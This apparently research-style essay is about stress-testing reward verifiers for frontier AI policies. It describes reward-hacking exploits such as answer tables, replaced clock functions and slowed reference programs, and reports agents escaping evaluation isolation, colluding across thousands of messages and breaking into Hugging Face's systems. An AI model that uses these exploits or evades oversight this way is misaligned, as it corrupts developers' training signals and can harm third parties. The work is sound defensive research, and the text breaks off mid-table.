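# Stress-testing rewards for frontier policies when no stronger optimizer exists

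## What a reward stress test does and why testers want a stronger optimizer

A reward stress test searches for flaws in the score a developer plans to use to train an AI model. Testers do this before training or separately from it, because a model trained on a flawed score tends to learn the behavior that the flaw rewards. They use these tests in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts instead of by imitating examples.

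The policy is the model being trained. It attempts a task, usually many times. A verifier, which may be an ordinary program or a second AI model, scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The average score rises over thousands of steps. The algorithm receives only the score, so the designer's real aim, such as a sound repair of a faulty program, affects training only to the extent that the score reflects it. The score is the proxy reward, and the designer's aim is the true reward.

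For models that write software, the proxy is usually a test suite. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how one is usually built. The developer takes a public software project as it stood before a bug was fixed, gives the policy a description of the bug, and then runs hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Passing these tests approximates a correct fix. If the policy passes them without correctly fixing the bug, training reinforces that behaviour just as it would a real solution.

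Suppose, for example, that the task is to write a function that decides whether a number is prime, and the verifier tries the function on five inputs. A program that looks for divisors earns the full proxy reward, but so does one that contains only a table of the five inputs and their answers, which is useless for every other number. The table is an exploit, a way to earn high proxy reward without achieving what the true reward measures. If the policy writes such a table when most of its honest attempts still fail, the next update makes tables more likely, so the next batch of attempts contains more of them, and the following update reinforces them again. *Countdown-Code* (2026) presents a minimal coding environment for studying this gap between proxy and true reward. The tests supply the proxy reward and a separate check of the mathematics supplies the true one, so experimenters can compare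 the two.

Verifiers that are AI models have a different kind of flaw. During experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a policy learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its answers. The strings overwhelmed the judge model, which passed answers that should have failed. Adding a style check stopped this.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an office robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore switches off its own vision. They also noted that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to exploit its reward dangerously. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the role of capability using nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments. In one environment, the policy controlled a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of traffic,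 while the true aim was a short commute. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept traffic on the main road moving fast. In an Atari game, longer training raised both the proxy and true reward at first, then lowered the true reward. A reward can therefore look sound at one level of optimization and fail at a higher one, sometimes with an abrupt change in behaviour between the two.

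### The steps of a stress test

The tester first freezes the reward so that everyone knows which version is under attack. An attacker, which can be a model, a person or a team, then tries to maximize that reward by any means available. The attacker may earn a high score by doing the task, so someone has to sort the honest successes from the exploits. The tester repairs the verifier against each exploit, freezes the new version and starts again.

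Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated the whole cycle with language models in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. One of their examples comes from KernelBench, a set of tasks that reward fast code for graphics processors. The verifier timed each submission with a standard Python clock function, which Python lets a program replace. An attacker that substitutes a clock that always reads zero gets credit for infinite speed. The tester can fix this by moving the timing into a separate process that the submission cannot modify.

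The sorting step matters because models told to cheat sometimes produce legitimate solutions instead. When the same team asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks, 4,848 attempts passed the verifiers. A judge model classed 75% of those as exploits, and the rest were legitimate solutions. The team checked by hand the first 49 environments in which the judge had reported an exploit and found no false alarms, but this check could not find exploits that the judge had mistaken for legitimate solutions.

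Patching a verifier can also make it reject legitimate solutions. A verifier that rejects everything can't be exploited but is useless for training, so the loop includes a third model that attempts the task honestly after each patch. On KernelBench, the team instead checked patches against a single reference solution to save resources. The repairing model blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code along with the real exploits, and the check did not catch the mistake.

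The loop has to repeat because a task often has several holes. One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Attackers passed it by installing empty packages under the right names, by starting a dummy process with the right label, and by replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected lines. Closing one of these routes leaves the other two open. The loop stops when the attacker fails three times in a row. Zhong and colleagues then describe the task as robust "against the current hacker", though a different attacker might still get through.

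### Ability and propensity

A model's ability to find an exploit when told to look for one is different from how often it uses one when simply given the task. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured ability by instructing Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to earn the reward on 102 command-line tasks from the Terminal Bench benchmark without solving them. Before any repair to the verifiers, it succeeded on 87.3% of the tasks and in 69.9% of individual attempts.

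Measuring a model's propensity to cheat requires a different experiment, in which nobody asks for an exploit. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters one test so that it contradicts the written specification, for instance by requiring that 7 not be prime. It counts every pass as cheating, because a program that follows the specification cannot pass. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) applied the same design to 20 small Python tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its episodes. After the experimenters added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over the tests, none of the seven models tested cheated in any of 280 further episodes.

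The two studies used different models and tasks, so the difference between their percentages is not meaningful. The effect of the added sentence is more informative, because it reduced the models' propensity to special-case a test to zero, almost certainly without making them less able to do it. In *ImpossibleBench*, too, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks from 92% to 1%.

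A stress test mainly checks what a policy is able to do, because training can turn an ability into a habit. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs of two small language models on coding problems with known loopholes. They defined the onset of exploitation as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts exploit the reward. A policy's exploitation rate before training did not determine when onset came. Some policies that rarely exploited the reward at first discovered the loophole during training and quickly began using it more often, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached onset at different times. The models were small and the loopholes simple, but the mechanism is the same as in the prime-number case, and an occasional success is enough to start it.

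### Reach and coverage

A tester therefore has to know which exploits the policy could find during training. Here, the reach of an attacker or a policy means the set of exploits it finds with appreciable probability within a given budget of attempts, time or computation. An exploit can be well within a model's power to carry out and still lie outside its reach. On one KernelBench task, the verifier computed speedup as the reference program's running time divided by the submission's, so an attacker could gain by slowing the reference down. Attackers that could read the verifier's source code found this exploit and used it twice. No attacker did so in 49 attempts without the source code, although Zhong and colleagues point out that the exploit doesn't strictly require access to it.

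A stress test reassures only if it meets a condition that may be called coverage:

Reach(policy, training budget) ⊆ Reach(attacker, test budget)

In words, the attacker finds in the test every exploit that the policy would find in training. The total number it finds doesn't matter. An attacker that finds a thousand exploits still fails if it misses one that the policy later finds, and any exploits it finds beyond the policy's reach are just unnecessary work. Even with coverage, testers still have to repair the exploits properly, because a bad patch leaves the exploit usable.

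Both sides of the formula contain a budget, so a short test can pass a flawed reward even when the attacker and the policy are the same model. Suppose the model finds an exploit once in 10,000 attempts. A test of 300 attempts has about a 3% chance of producing it. The runs of Deng and colleagues averaged some 59,000 attempts each, enough for the exploit to appear about six times even without reinforcement. Training also reinforces the exploit from the first time it earns reward. A short trial training run has the same weakness as a short test, because it may end before the onset of exploitation.

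More attempts may not make up for an attacker's weakness. If an exploit depends on understanding how a timing routine works, or on a chain of several steps, each of which the attacker usually gets wrong, the chance of finding it on any one attempt may be too small for any practical number of attempts to succeed. The verifier then passes the test with the same result a sound verifier would get, and that result becomes misleading as soon as a more capable policy begins to train against the verifier.

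The obvious remedy is to attack the reward with an optimizer stronger than the policy. If the stronger optimizer can find every exploit the policy can, then its failure to find one is good evidence that the policy won't find one either. This capability asymmetry is the usual reason for expecting a test to cover the exploits the policy could find, and it means testers don't need to know in detail what those are. The assumption that a more capable optimizer can find everything a less capable one can is plausible as a general rule, but it isn't guaranteed.

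### Why testers search for flaws instead of proving their absence

It would be better still to prove that a reward has no exploits and dispense with attackers altogether. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what such a proof would require. Write J₁(π) for the proxy reward that a policy π earns on average and J₂(π) for the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

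J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that moving from π to π′ improves the score and worsens the result. If no such two policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and a developer can optimize the proxy as hard as they like without ever trading true reward for it.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot's plan for each room is either to clean it or to leave it alone, the proxy is safe, because no plan with a higher proxy reward has a lower true reward. This is no longer true if the robot can clean rooms at random. Suppose one plan always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.4, which gives an average proxy reward of 0.4 and an average true reward of 1.4. Another plan cleans only the attic, with probability 0.5, so both rewards average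 0.5. The second plan has a higher proxy reward but is much worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is true in general. Over the set of all policies that may act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one is constant, and so cannot guide training, or if both rank every policy in the same order. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, and when two linear functions point in even slightly different directions, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The problem remains if we consider only policies that already score close to the best, but for a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

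The theorem covers only finite environments and uses a strict definition of hackability, arguably too strict by the paper's own account. Under that definition, a reward is hackable if some policy could exploit it, whether or not any actual training run would arrive at that policy. Still, the result rules out the most attractive shortcut around testing. A designer whose proxy ranked all policies exactly as the true reward does would hardly need to test it, but designers of real tasks have no such proxy. They have to test which exploits a particular policy will find under a particular amount of optimization.

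### Exploits in frontier models

In 2022 Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, given some care. Observations by METR, an organization that evaluates frontier AI models, make that harder to say of the models of 2025. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini report that when METR ran OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, the model exploited the scoring in 30.4% of runs. In some, it replaced the time function to trick the scoring pipeline, much as in the KernelBench case. The rate depends heavily on the tasks. The Decoder, in *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI model to date*, reported that METR's audit of the model found such behaviour in only about 1–2% of test cases. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, found exploits in all ten runs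 on a single RE-Bench task, and in three of ten after an instruction was added. That is slight evidence by itself, but it agrees with METR's finding and with what others have observed about the effect of wording.

Newer models still behave this way. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In some tasks the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR also estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither number robust. Because the scoring did not distinguish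 cheating from legitimate success, a training run on the same tasks would have rewarded both.

Hard tasks appear to bring the behaviour out. Gui gave nine models difficult repair tasks in a sealed environment with every trace of the answer removed, and nearly all of them searched for it anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Developers need hard problems to train their best models, so the rewards most in need of a stress test are the ones meant for the most capable policies. A developer can test a weaker model's reward by using a stronger model as the attacker, but has no stronger model to use when the policy is already the strongest optimizer.

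## The argument that the strongest policy cannot be fully tested in advance

Without a stronger optimizer, a developer loses the usual reason for trusting a stress test. Amodei and colleagues noticed the difficulty in 2016. They suggested making the reward an agent in its own right, which would search for cases that the trained system rates highly and a human would rate low. They added that this checking agent would have to be "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the agent seeking reward. The developer of a frontier policy has no such agent, because a frontier policy is at least as capable as any other model available to its developer. The argument has four premises:

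1. A stress test finds only exploits within the attacker's reach.
2. Reach grows with capability, so a more capable model finds exploits that a less capable one misses.
3. No attacker available to the developer is more capable than the frontier policy.
4. Training makes the policy more capable than the snapshot of it that exists before the run.

Therefore, a clean test, in which the attacker finds no exploits or none that survive repair, does not establish coverage.

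If only the first three premises were true, the developer could at least match the policy's capability by using the policy as its own attacker. But the policy improves during training, and by the end of the run it is more capable than any model that could have tested the reward beforehand. It can probably find exploits that none of those models could.

### What does not follow

A clean test shows that Reach(attacker) = ∅ for the budget the tester used. If coverage holds, the policy's reach is also empty, so it will find nothing to exploit. Without coverage, the policy's reach may or may not be empty, so the reward could still be sound. Coverage may hold even without a stronger attacker, because greater capability is only one reason to expect it and a weaker attacker might have some other advantage that provides it. Weak-to-strong hardening, which uses a weaker model to repair verifiers for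 stronger ones, is based on this hope.

A policy that could find an exploit will not necessarily use it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. It also compared 1,344 passing solutions from five of the benchmark's highest-scoring models with the reference solutions. AI reviewers confirmed only 12 of the passing solutions (0.9%) as wrong. Both counts are lower bounds, but they suggest that the models mostly solved these tasks without exploits.

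More capable models may even rely less on exploits. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could optimize against with their scores on held-out tests. The gap tended to be smaller for more capable models, apparently because they were better at working out what the tests were meant to check. But even the strongest models had some gap, and harder tasks may widen it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text-based games and found that most models used them more often as the games became harder.

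Their results also show that a model that avoids one way of cheating may still use another. GPT-5.4 never opened a planted file containing the solution, but it exploited a planted bug in the game's code in 28% of its runs.

### Evidence that does not come from an attacker

Premise 1 is true almost by definition, but an attacker can miss more than people might expect. Rajan gave an attacker built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 up to an hour on each task in Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks have scientific outputs such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. The attacker failed to earn the reward on any of the 61 tasks it finished.

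Rajan then ran a simpler test on 40 of the tasks. A script took the correct outputs, corrupted them in 780 ways, for example by rescaling them or shuffling their rows, and ran each corrupted version through the task's verifier. Five verifiers accepted outputs they should have rejected. One checked only the number of rows in each table and its minimum value, so it gave full reward to a table in which the locations of the best results were not numeric. The attacker had finished four of these five tasks and found nothing.

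So a tester doesn't have to rely on an attacker alone. The script needed no language model, but it could find only the weaknesses that its list of corruptions happened to cover.

A developer might avoid having to search for certain exploits by designing the reward so that they are impossible. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes design principles against reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, and claims that they hold however capable the agent becomes. If that is right, and the developer implements the design correctly, no attacker needs to check for this class of exploit. The tester must still search for other classes, because a verifier that the policy cannot touch may still accept a wrong answer, as the prime-number tests accept a table of five inputs.

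### Two attackers on the same tasks

The best direct evidence that reach grows with capability is Rajan's comparison of two attackers on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Each attacker saw the bug description, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

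Rajan separated exploits from accidental repairs by running the passing patches and the reference fix on 6 to 12 further inputs per task, using a short program that a second model wrote for each task. A task counted as exploitable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference. One patch was supposed to convert binary data but returned the single value that the test expected, whatever the input.

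| Attacker | Exploitable tasks | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference fix withheld | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Sonnet 4 exploited 11 of the 49 tasks. With the same prompt, Sonnet 5.5 exploited 28, 29 and 28 in three separate runs. If a developer had used Sonnet 4 to test these rewards before training Sonnet 5.5 on them, the test would have found no exploits in 38 tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 could have exploited at least 17 of those.

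This is true even if Sonnet 4 found some exploits that Sonnet 5.5 missed. Counts of exploitable tasks cannot show whether Sonnet 5.5 would find every exploit that Sonnet 4 can.

Most of the increase seems to come from ordinary coding skill. Sonnet 4 wrote a patch that passed the tests on 14 tasks, and 11 of those were exploitable. In its first run, Sonnet 5.5 did so on 32 tasks, and 28 were exploitable. When either model could pass the tests, it could usually pass them with a wrong patch. If this holds more widely, a developer can't make a policy better at writing working code without also increasing the number of tasks it can exploit.

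The headline rates probably overstate the number of real exploits, because a patch that behaves differently from the reference may still be a valid repair. The stricter count includes only tasks where the difference appeared on an input that the bug description mentioned. Sonnet 5.5's rate on this count is still more than twice Sonnet 4's, but the evidence is much weaker because Sonnet 5.5 has only 9 to 12 such tasks and Sonnet 4 has 4.

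A policy in training wouldn't see the reference fix, so the runs that withheld it are closer to training conditions. In those runs, Sonnet 5.5 exploited 14, 18 and 15 tasks. Part of the drop has a harmless explanation, since an attacker that doesn't know the reference fix often writes it by mistake. Without the reference, 28 of 91 passing patches matched it, compared with 6 of 141 when the attacker could see what to avoid. Even so, Sonnet 5.5 without the reference exploited more tasks than Sonnet 4 did with it, although on the stricter count the two were about equal.

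The tasks also come from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 software projects, both attackers come from one company, and Sonnet 4 had a single run. A person read Sonnet 4's passing patches, and its rate falls to 16.3% if only the patches that person called hacks are counted. Nobody read Sonnet 5.5's patches. The difference of 17 tasks out of 49 is too large to attribute to chance, and the comparison supports premise 2 for one pair of models on one kind of verifier. It can't show how reach changes across a wide range of capability.

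### When the target is stronger than the attacker

Broader evidence comes from a different kind of attack, jailbreaks, which try to make a model give harmful answers that its developer trained it to refuse. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. It measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the attack success rate as the share of harmful requests for which at least one of up to 25 attempts succeeded.

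Averaged over targets, an attacker's success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For any one target, success depended on the gap between the two models. Write a for the attacker's exam score and t for the target's. The gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and the median curve for the targets is roughly

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

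An attacker's success falls steeply once the target is the more capable model. When the two are equally capable, δ is zero and the curve gives a success rate of about 31%. When the attacker scores 50% on the exam and the target scores 73%, δ is about −1 and the attacker succeeds on about 7% of requests. If the scores are reversed, it succeeds on about 72%.

The curve leaves out four early Llama models, which resisted much stronger attackers than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually heavy safety training explains this.

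The result that attack success rises with the attacker's capability when the targets stay the same applies to stress tests, and it supports premise 2. The rest of the curve doesn't apply, because a more capable jailbreak target is better at recognizing what a request is really for and can refuse it. A fixed test suite can't do this, so the attacker's success rate against it doesn't fall when a stronger policy will be trained on it. The danger is that the policy finds exploits that the attacker missed.

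The analogy is closer when the verifier is a judge model, especially one that the developer builds from the policy. The judge may then become harder to fool as the policy improves, which makes a test by a weaker attacker harder to interpret. The attacker may fail because the judge is more capable than it is, while the policy, which is as capable as the judge, might succeed. If fooling a judge followed the median jailbreak curve, the weaker attacker in the example above would succeed 7% of the time and the policy 31% of the time. Those figures are not reliable for judges, but the weaker attacker would plausibly succeed less often than the policy, so its failure is weak evidence that the policy would fail too.

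### Whether a stronger attacker is really missing

Premise 3 treats capability as a single scale with the frontier policy at the top. Real models have uneven abilities, and attacking different verifiers takes different skills. Fooling a judge model may depend on persuasion, while cheating a timing routine depends on knowing how programs run. In the jailbreak study, attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores on the social science parts of the exam than on the scientific and technical parts. A model that is weaker overall might therefore be better than the policy at attacking a particular verifier.

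A developer could also train a specialist attacker. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might do much better than its general capability suggests, but note that existing specialists often transfer poorly to newer targets. Poor transfer would matter less for a frozen verifier, because the developer could train the specialist directly on that verifier.

These are good objections to premise 3 as a universal claim, but they don't show that testing can cover every kind of exploit. A specialist may be far better than the policy at finding timing exploits and still miss a flaw in how the verifier compares text. To replace a generally stronger optimizer, a developer would need to know every kind of exploit the policy might find and have a specialist for each.

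Another developer may have a stronger model. If that company sells access to it, developers with weaker models can use it to test their rewards, so their best policies are not frontier policies in the sense used here. The argument then applies only to the developer with the strongest model. However, developers using a competitor's model would have to reveal their training tasks to that competitor, and the model might refuse to help.

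Panfilov and colleagues had to remove the safety training from open models before using them as attackers, and they used closed models only as targets. Refusal seems to be less of a problem when the target is a test suite, since Anthropic's closed models attacked test suites for both Rajan and the weak-to-strong hardening experiments. A harder problem is that the borrowed model must be stronger than the policy will be at the end of training, and nobody knows in advance how strong the policy will be.

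### How much training extends the policy's reach

Premise 4 is the most disputed of the four, even though the purpose of training is to make the policy more capable. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by teaching it to do something new or by making it more reliable at something it already does occasionally. Researchers distinguish the two using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If training only improves reliability, pass@1 rises but pass@k for large k does not.

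*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern. During training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once.

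If exploits behave like these problems, premise 4 is much less worrying. Given enough attempts, the snapshot could already find any exploit that the trained policy finds. It might even find a wider range of exploits than the trained policy would.

In other experiments, training produced abilities that sampling hadn't revealed. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a small model failed every problem in a family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after training in stages. The study of the 29 mathematics problems also found a modest real gain in accuracy, from 30.0% to 40.8%, after another 2,000 training steps.

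*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflict. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning extended what a model could do in 128 attempts only when its earlier training had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were at the edge of its competence. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the current consensus in similar terms.

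None of these studies measured exploits, but their results suggest which exploits a snapshot is likely to miss. Any coding model has seen many programs that look up answers in a table, so a patient tester should be able to get the snapshot to produce that exploit. An exploit that depends on quirks of a new training environment and takes several unfamiliar steps is more like the puzzles, so the snapshot is more likely to miss it.

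Training can also make such an exploit more likely without ever rewarding it directly. Suppose the exploit has two parts, and the snapshot does each in one attempt out of 100, independently of the other. It will do both about once in 10,000 attempts. If the first part, such as inspecting the environment's files, also helps solve tasks honestly, training may lead the policy to do it in nearly every attempt. The full exploit then appears about once in 100 attempts.

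There is some evidence that exploitation rises with training, but it doesn't settle whether training lets a policy find exploits that a weaker one couldn't. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling model with reinforcement learning added, on identical tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited its rewards substantially more often. It may have gained new ability or only become more inclined to cheat. A tester who told DeepSeek-V3 to cheat beforehand would have missed any exploits that depended on new ability.

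### Testing the reward after the run

The argument applies only to tests before training. After the run, the developer can attack the reward again with the trained policy, which is more capable than the models available before, and later with models that are better still. If any of these models finds an exploit, the developer can repair the verifier before using it again and check whether the policy learned the exploit. If it did, the developer can only train the behaviour out or discard the policy and pay for another run.

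Rajan's audit of an existing training set shows what a late test can find. The set contains 5,016 recorded attempts at software repairs, each kept because it passed the tests. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model, learned by imitating these attempts. This wasn't strictly reinforcement learning, but the tests determined what the model learned from, much as a reward would.

Rajan used programs written by a much newer model to compare 873 of the attempts with the reference fixes. Of these attempts, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference fix on a case that the bug description mentioned. One AI reviewer judged 60 of the 873 (6.9%) to be wrong repairs, and a second reviewer's verdicts gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked these cases. One of the wrong repairs recognized the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table.

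By then, the model had already learned from these attempts. Rajan has since confirmed 324 wrong repairs in the set and produced working tests that reject 290 of them, which can benefit the next model trained on the data. Developers can use each generation of models to clean up the rewards of the previous one. But the newest policy still trains on rewards that only less capable models have attacked, unless the developer also audits the reward with snapshots of the policy during the run.

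### The Hugging Face incident

Waiting for a later model is less acceptable if an exploit can do harm before anyone finds it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

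OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR concluded that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answer keys. OpenAI instead describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. In both accounts, the agents were looking for a way to earn a passing score without completing the task as intended. Many of them may have had no other way to pass. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

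Most of the agents had already worked out how to produce the answer the scorer required, but the benchmark's public description led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents' continued attempts to defeat the check did not raise their scores.

A stress test of the scorer alone could have found the first exploit, the shortcut to the answer, but it could hardly have found the rest, which involved shared infrastructure and another company's servers. No responsible tester would let an attacker break into a third party's systems, so even an attacker as capable as the policy could not try such routes.

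The incident also complicates the comparison of one attacker with one policy. METR found that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. When copies of a policy can cooperate, they may be able to do much more together than a test with a single copy would suggest.

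This was an evaluation, so it is evidence about what such agents can find but little evidence about how well a stress test would have worked. The investigation's data was missing a small part of the agents' communication, and there was so much material that METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable.

OpenAI's account connects the behaviour to training. The agents first left messages for each other during a training run in May, two months before the attack. In a run that contributed to the research model, training reinforced attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code, and the attempts became more frequent as the run went on.

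OpenAI also reports that the exploits it observes have become more complex as its models have become more capable. It gives an example but no measurements. An agent that had to recreate a software package discovered an unknown vulnerability in its testing interface, used it to reach the original package, copied that into its submission and received a high reward. To warn OpenAI about this exploit in advance, an attacker would have had to discover the same vulnerability.

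## Giving a weaker attacker more information

The coverage condition requires only that the attacker find whatever the policy would find. A less capable attacker might do that if it knew more about the verifier. The developer owns the verifier, so the tester can give the attacker an information advantage by showing it things that the policy never sees.

The most direct information to give an attacker is the verifier's source code. Without it, the attacker has to guess what the verifier checks, and it learns little from a wrong guess because the verifier returns only a score. With it, the attacker can look for a missing or careless check and build an exploit around it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 62 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 67 from Terminal-Bench-Science, with and without access to the tests. The model exploited three tasks, and did so only after reading the tests. One task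 was to decode a message stored as DNA. The verifier generated the message from a fixed random seed, so the model ran the same generator and submitted the message without decoding anything.

An attacker given a reference solution can avoid the correct answer, so fewer of its attempts turn out to be honest repairs. The tester can also use the reference solution to check patches to the verifier. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block known exploits, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference solution, so they would have penalized correct work.

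The tester can also reset the environment and let the attacker try again with a record of what went wrong. A policy in training has no memory of its other attempts, although the training algorithm gradually moves it towards whatever scored well.

Finally, the attacker can use its whole budget to look for ways to cheat. This isn't strictly information, but it similarly helps the attacker find more exploits. A policy that is trying to do the task may never attempt an exploit it could easily carry out. The attacker's advantage shrinks as the policy trains, because the algorithm rewards high scores however the policy gets them.

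### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues tested whether such advantages can make up for a weaker model. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to attack and repair verifiers, then tested the repaired verifiers against two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which could not read the verifiers' source code. In each round, Flash attacked the verifier, another copy of Flash repaired it, and a solver checked that honest work still passed.

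The attacker reads the verifier's source code and, before each new attempt, sees transcripts of its earlier failures. If a patch makes the solver fail, the loop undoes the patch and shows the repairing model what happened. The repairing models also share patches between tasks, so a fix to timing code reaches every task that uses that code.

On KernelBench, where all tasks use the same verifier, the team measured the result on one matrix multiplication task. The table gives the share of 49 attack programs from each stronger model that still earned a high reward.

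| Loop used for hardening | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 61% |
| No source access, no shared patches | 20% | 61% |
| Shared patches only | 0% | 6% |
| Source access only | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

The loop with neither aid stopped after two rounds because Flash found no more exploits. This met the loop's criterion for a robust verifier, but Opus 4.7's attacks still worked as often as before. Adding source access alone to the loop was enough to block them. Shared patches did almost as well, presumably because attacks on 100 tasks give many chances to find each flaw in the common code.

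The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the stronger models had no chance to look for a way around the repairs. They wrote their attack programs once, and Zhong and colleagues scored the same programs against every version of the verifier. The loop's final verifier also rejected every honest solution from both models, a failure that the reference-solution check had missed. The team then showed the repairing model some of the rejected solutions and had it loosen the verifier. After that, 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Opus's passed, and the attacks still failed.

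Terminal Bench is a harder test of the method because its tasks have different verifiers. Across 77 tasks, the loop cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate from 39% to 17%, but the repairs also lowered the share of honest attempts that passed from 76% to 65%. For one task about debugging a regression program, the repairing model added a comparison with reference gradients. This stopped attackers from faking a sign of convergence, but it also failed honest solutions that changed the objective in a reasonable way.

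Success fell less for exploits that human researchers had already published, from 50% to 39%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some of these exploits need creative leaps that current agents miss. Source access can't make up for that limitation.

Still, the attacker with source access found the KernelBench trick of slowing down the reference program, which 49 uninformed attempts had missed. It used Python's garbage collector, which keeps track of objects in memory, to locate the reference program, then made that program do pointless multiplications before each timed run. The verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times.

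A result of 0 in 49 is still compatible with a success rate as high as about 6% per attempt, so the policy might well find this exploit too over tens of thousands of attempts. Source access is therefore useful even if it only helps the attacker find, in a short test, exploits that the policy would eventually find in a long training run.

### Hardening verifiers with GPT-5.6-Luna

Zeng and colleagues ran a more demanding version of the experiment, with new attacks on every version of the verifier. GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, hardened the verifiers of 102 Terminal Bench tasks over up to 15 rounds.

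Before the first round, the team moved each verifier into a separate workspace. Only the agent's listed output files go into that workspace, so the agent can't overwrite the tests or replace the program that runs them. Luna then attacked with full access to the verifier's source code.

Each patch had to pass three checks. A model reviewed it for changes to what the task required, stored honest solutions had to pass again, and Luna had to solve the task from scratch without seeing the reference. On one task, a patch passed all 11 stored solutions but blocked a new honest one that needed a file the patch had removed from the list. The repairing model put the file back and kept the new defence.

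Three stronger models then made three attempts on each task. An attempt counted as a successful attack if it earned the reward and the judge, Sol, classified it as an exploit. The table shows the share of attempts that were successful attacks before and after hardening.

| Model | Attacks, source hidden | Attacks, source visible | Honest attempts |
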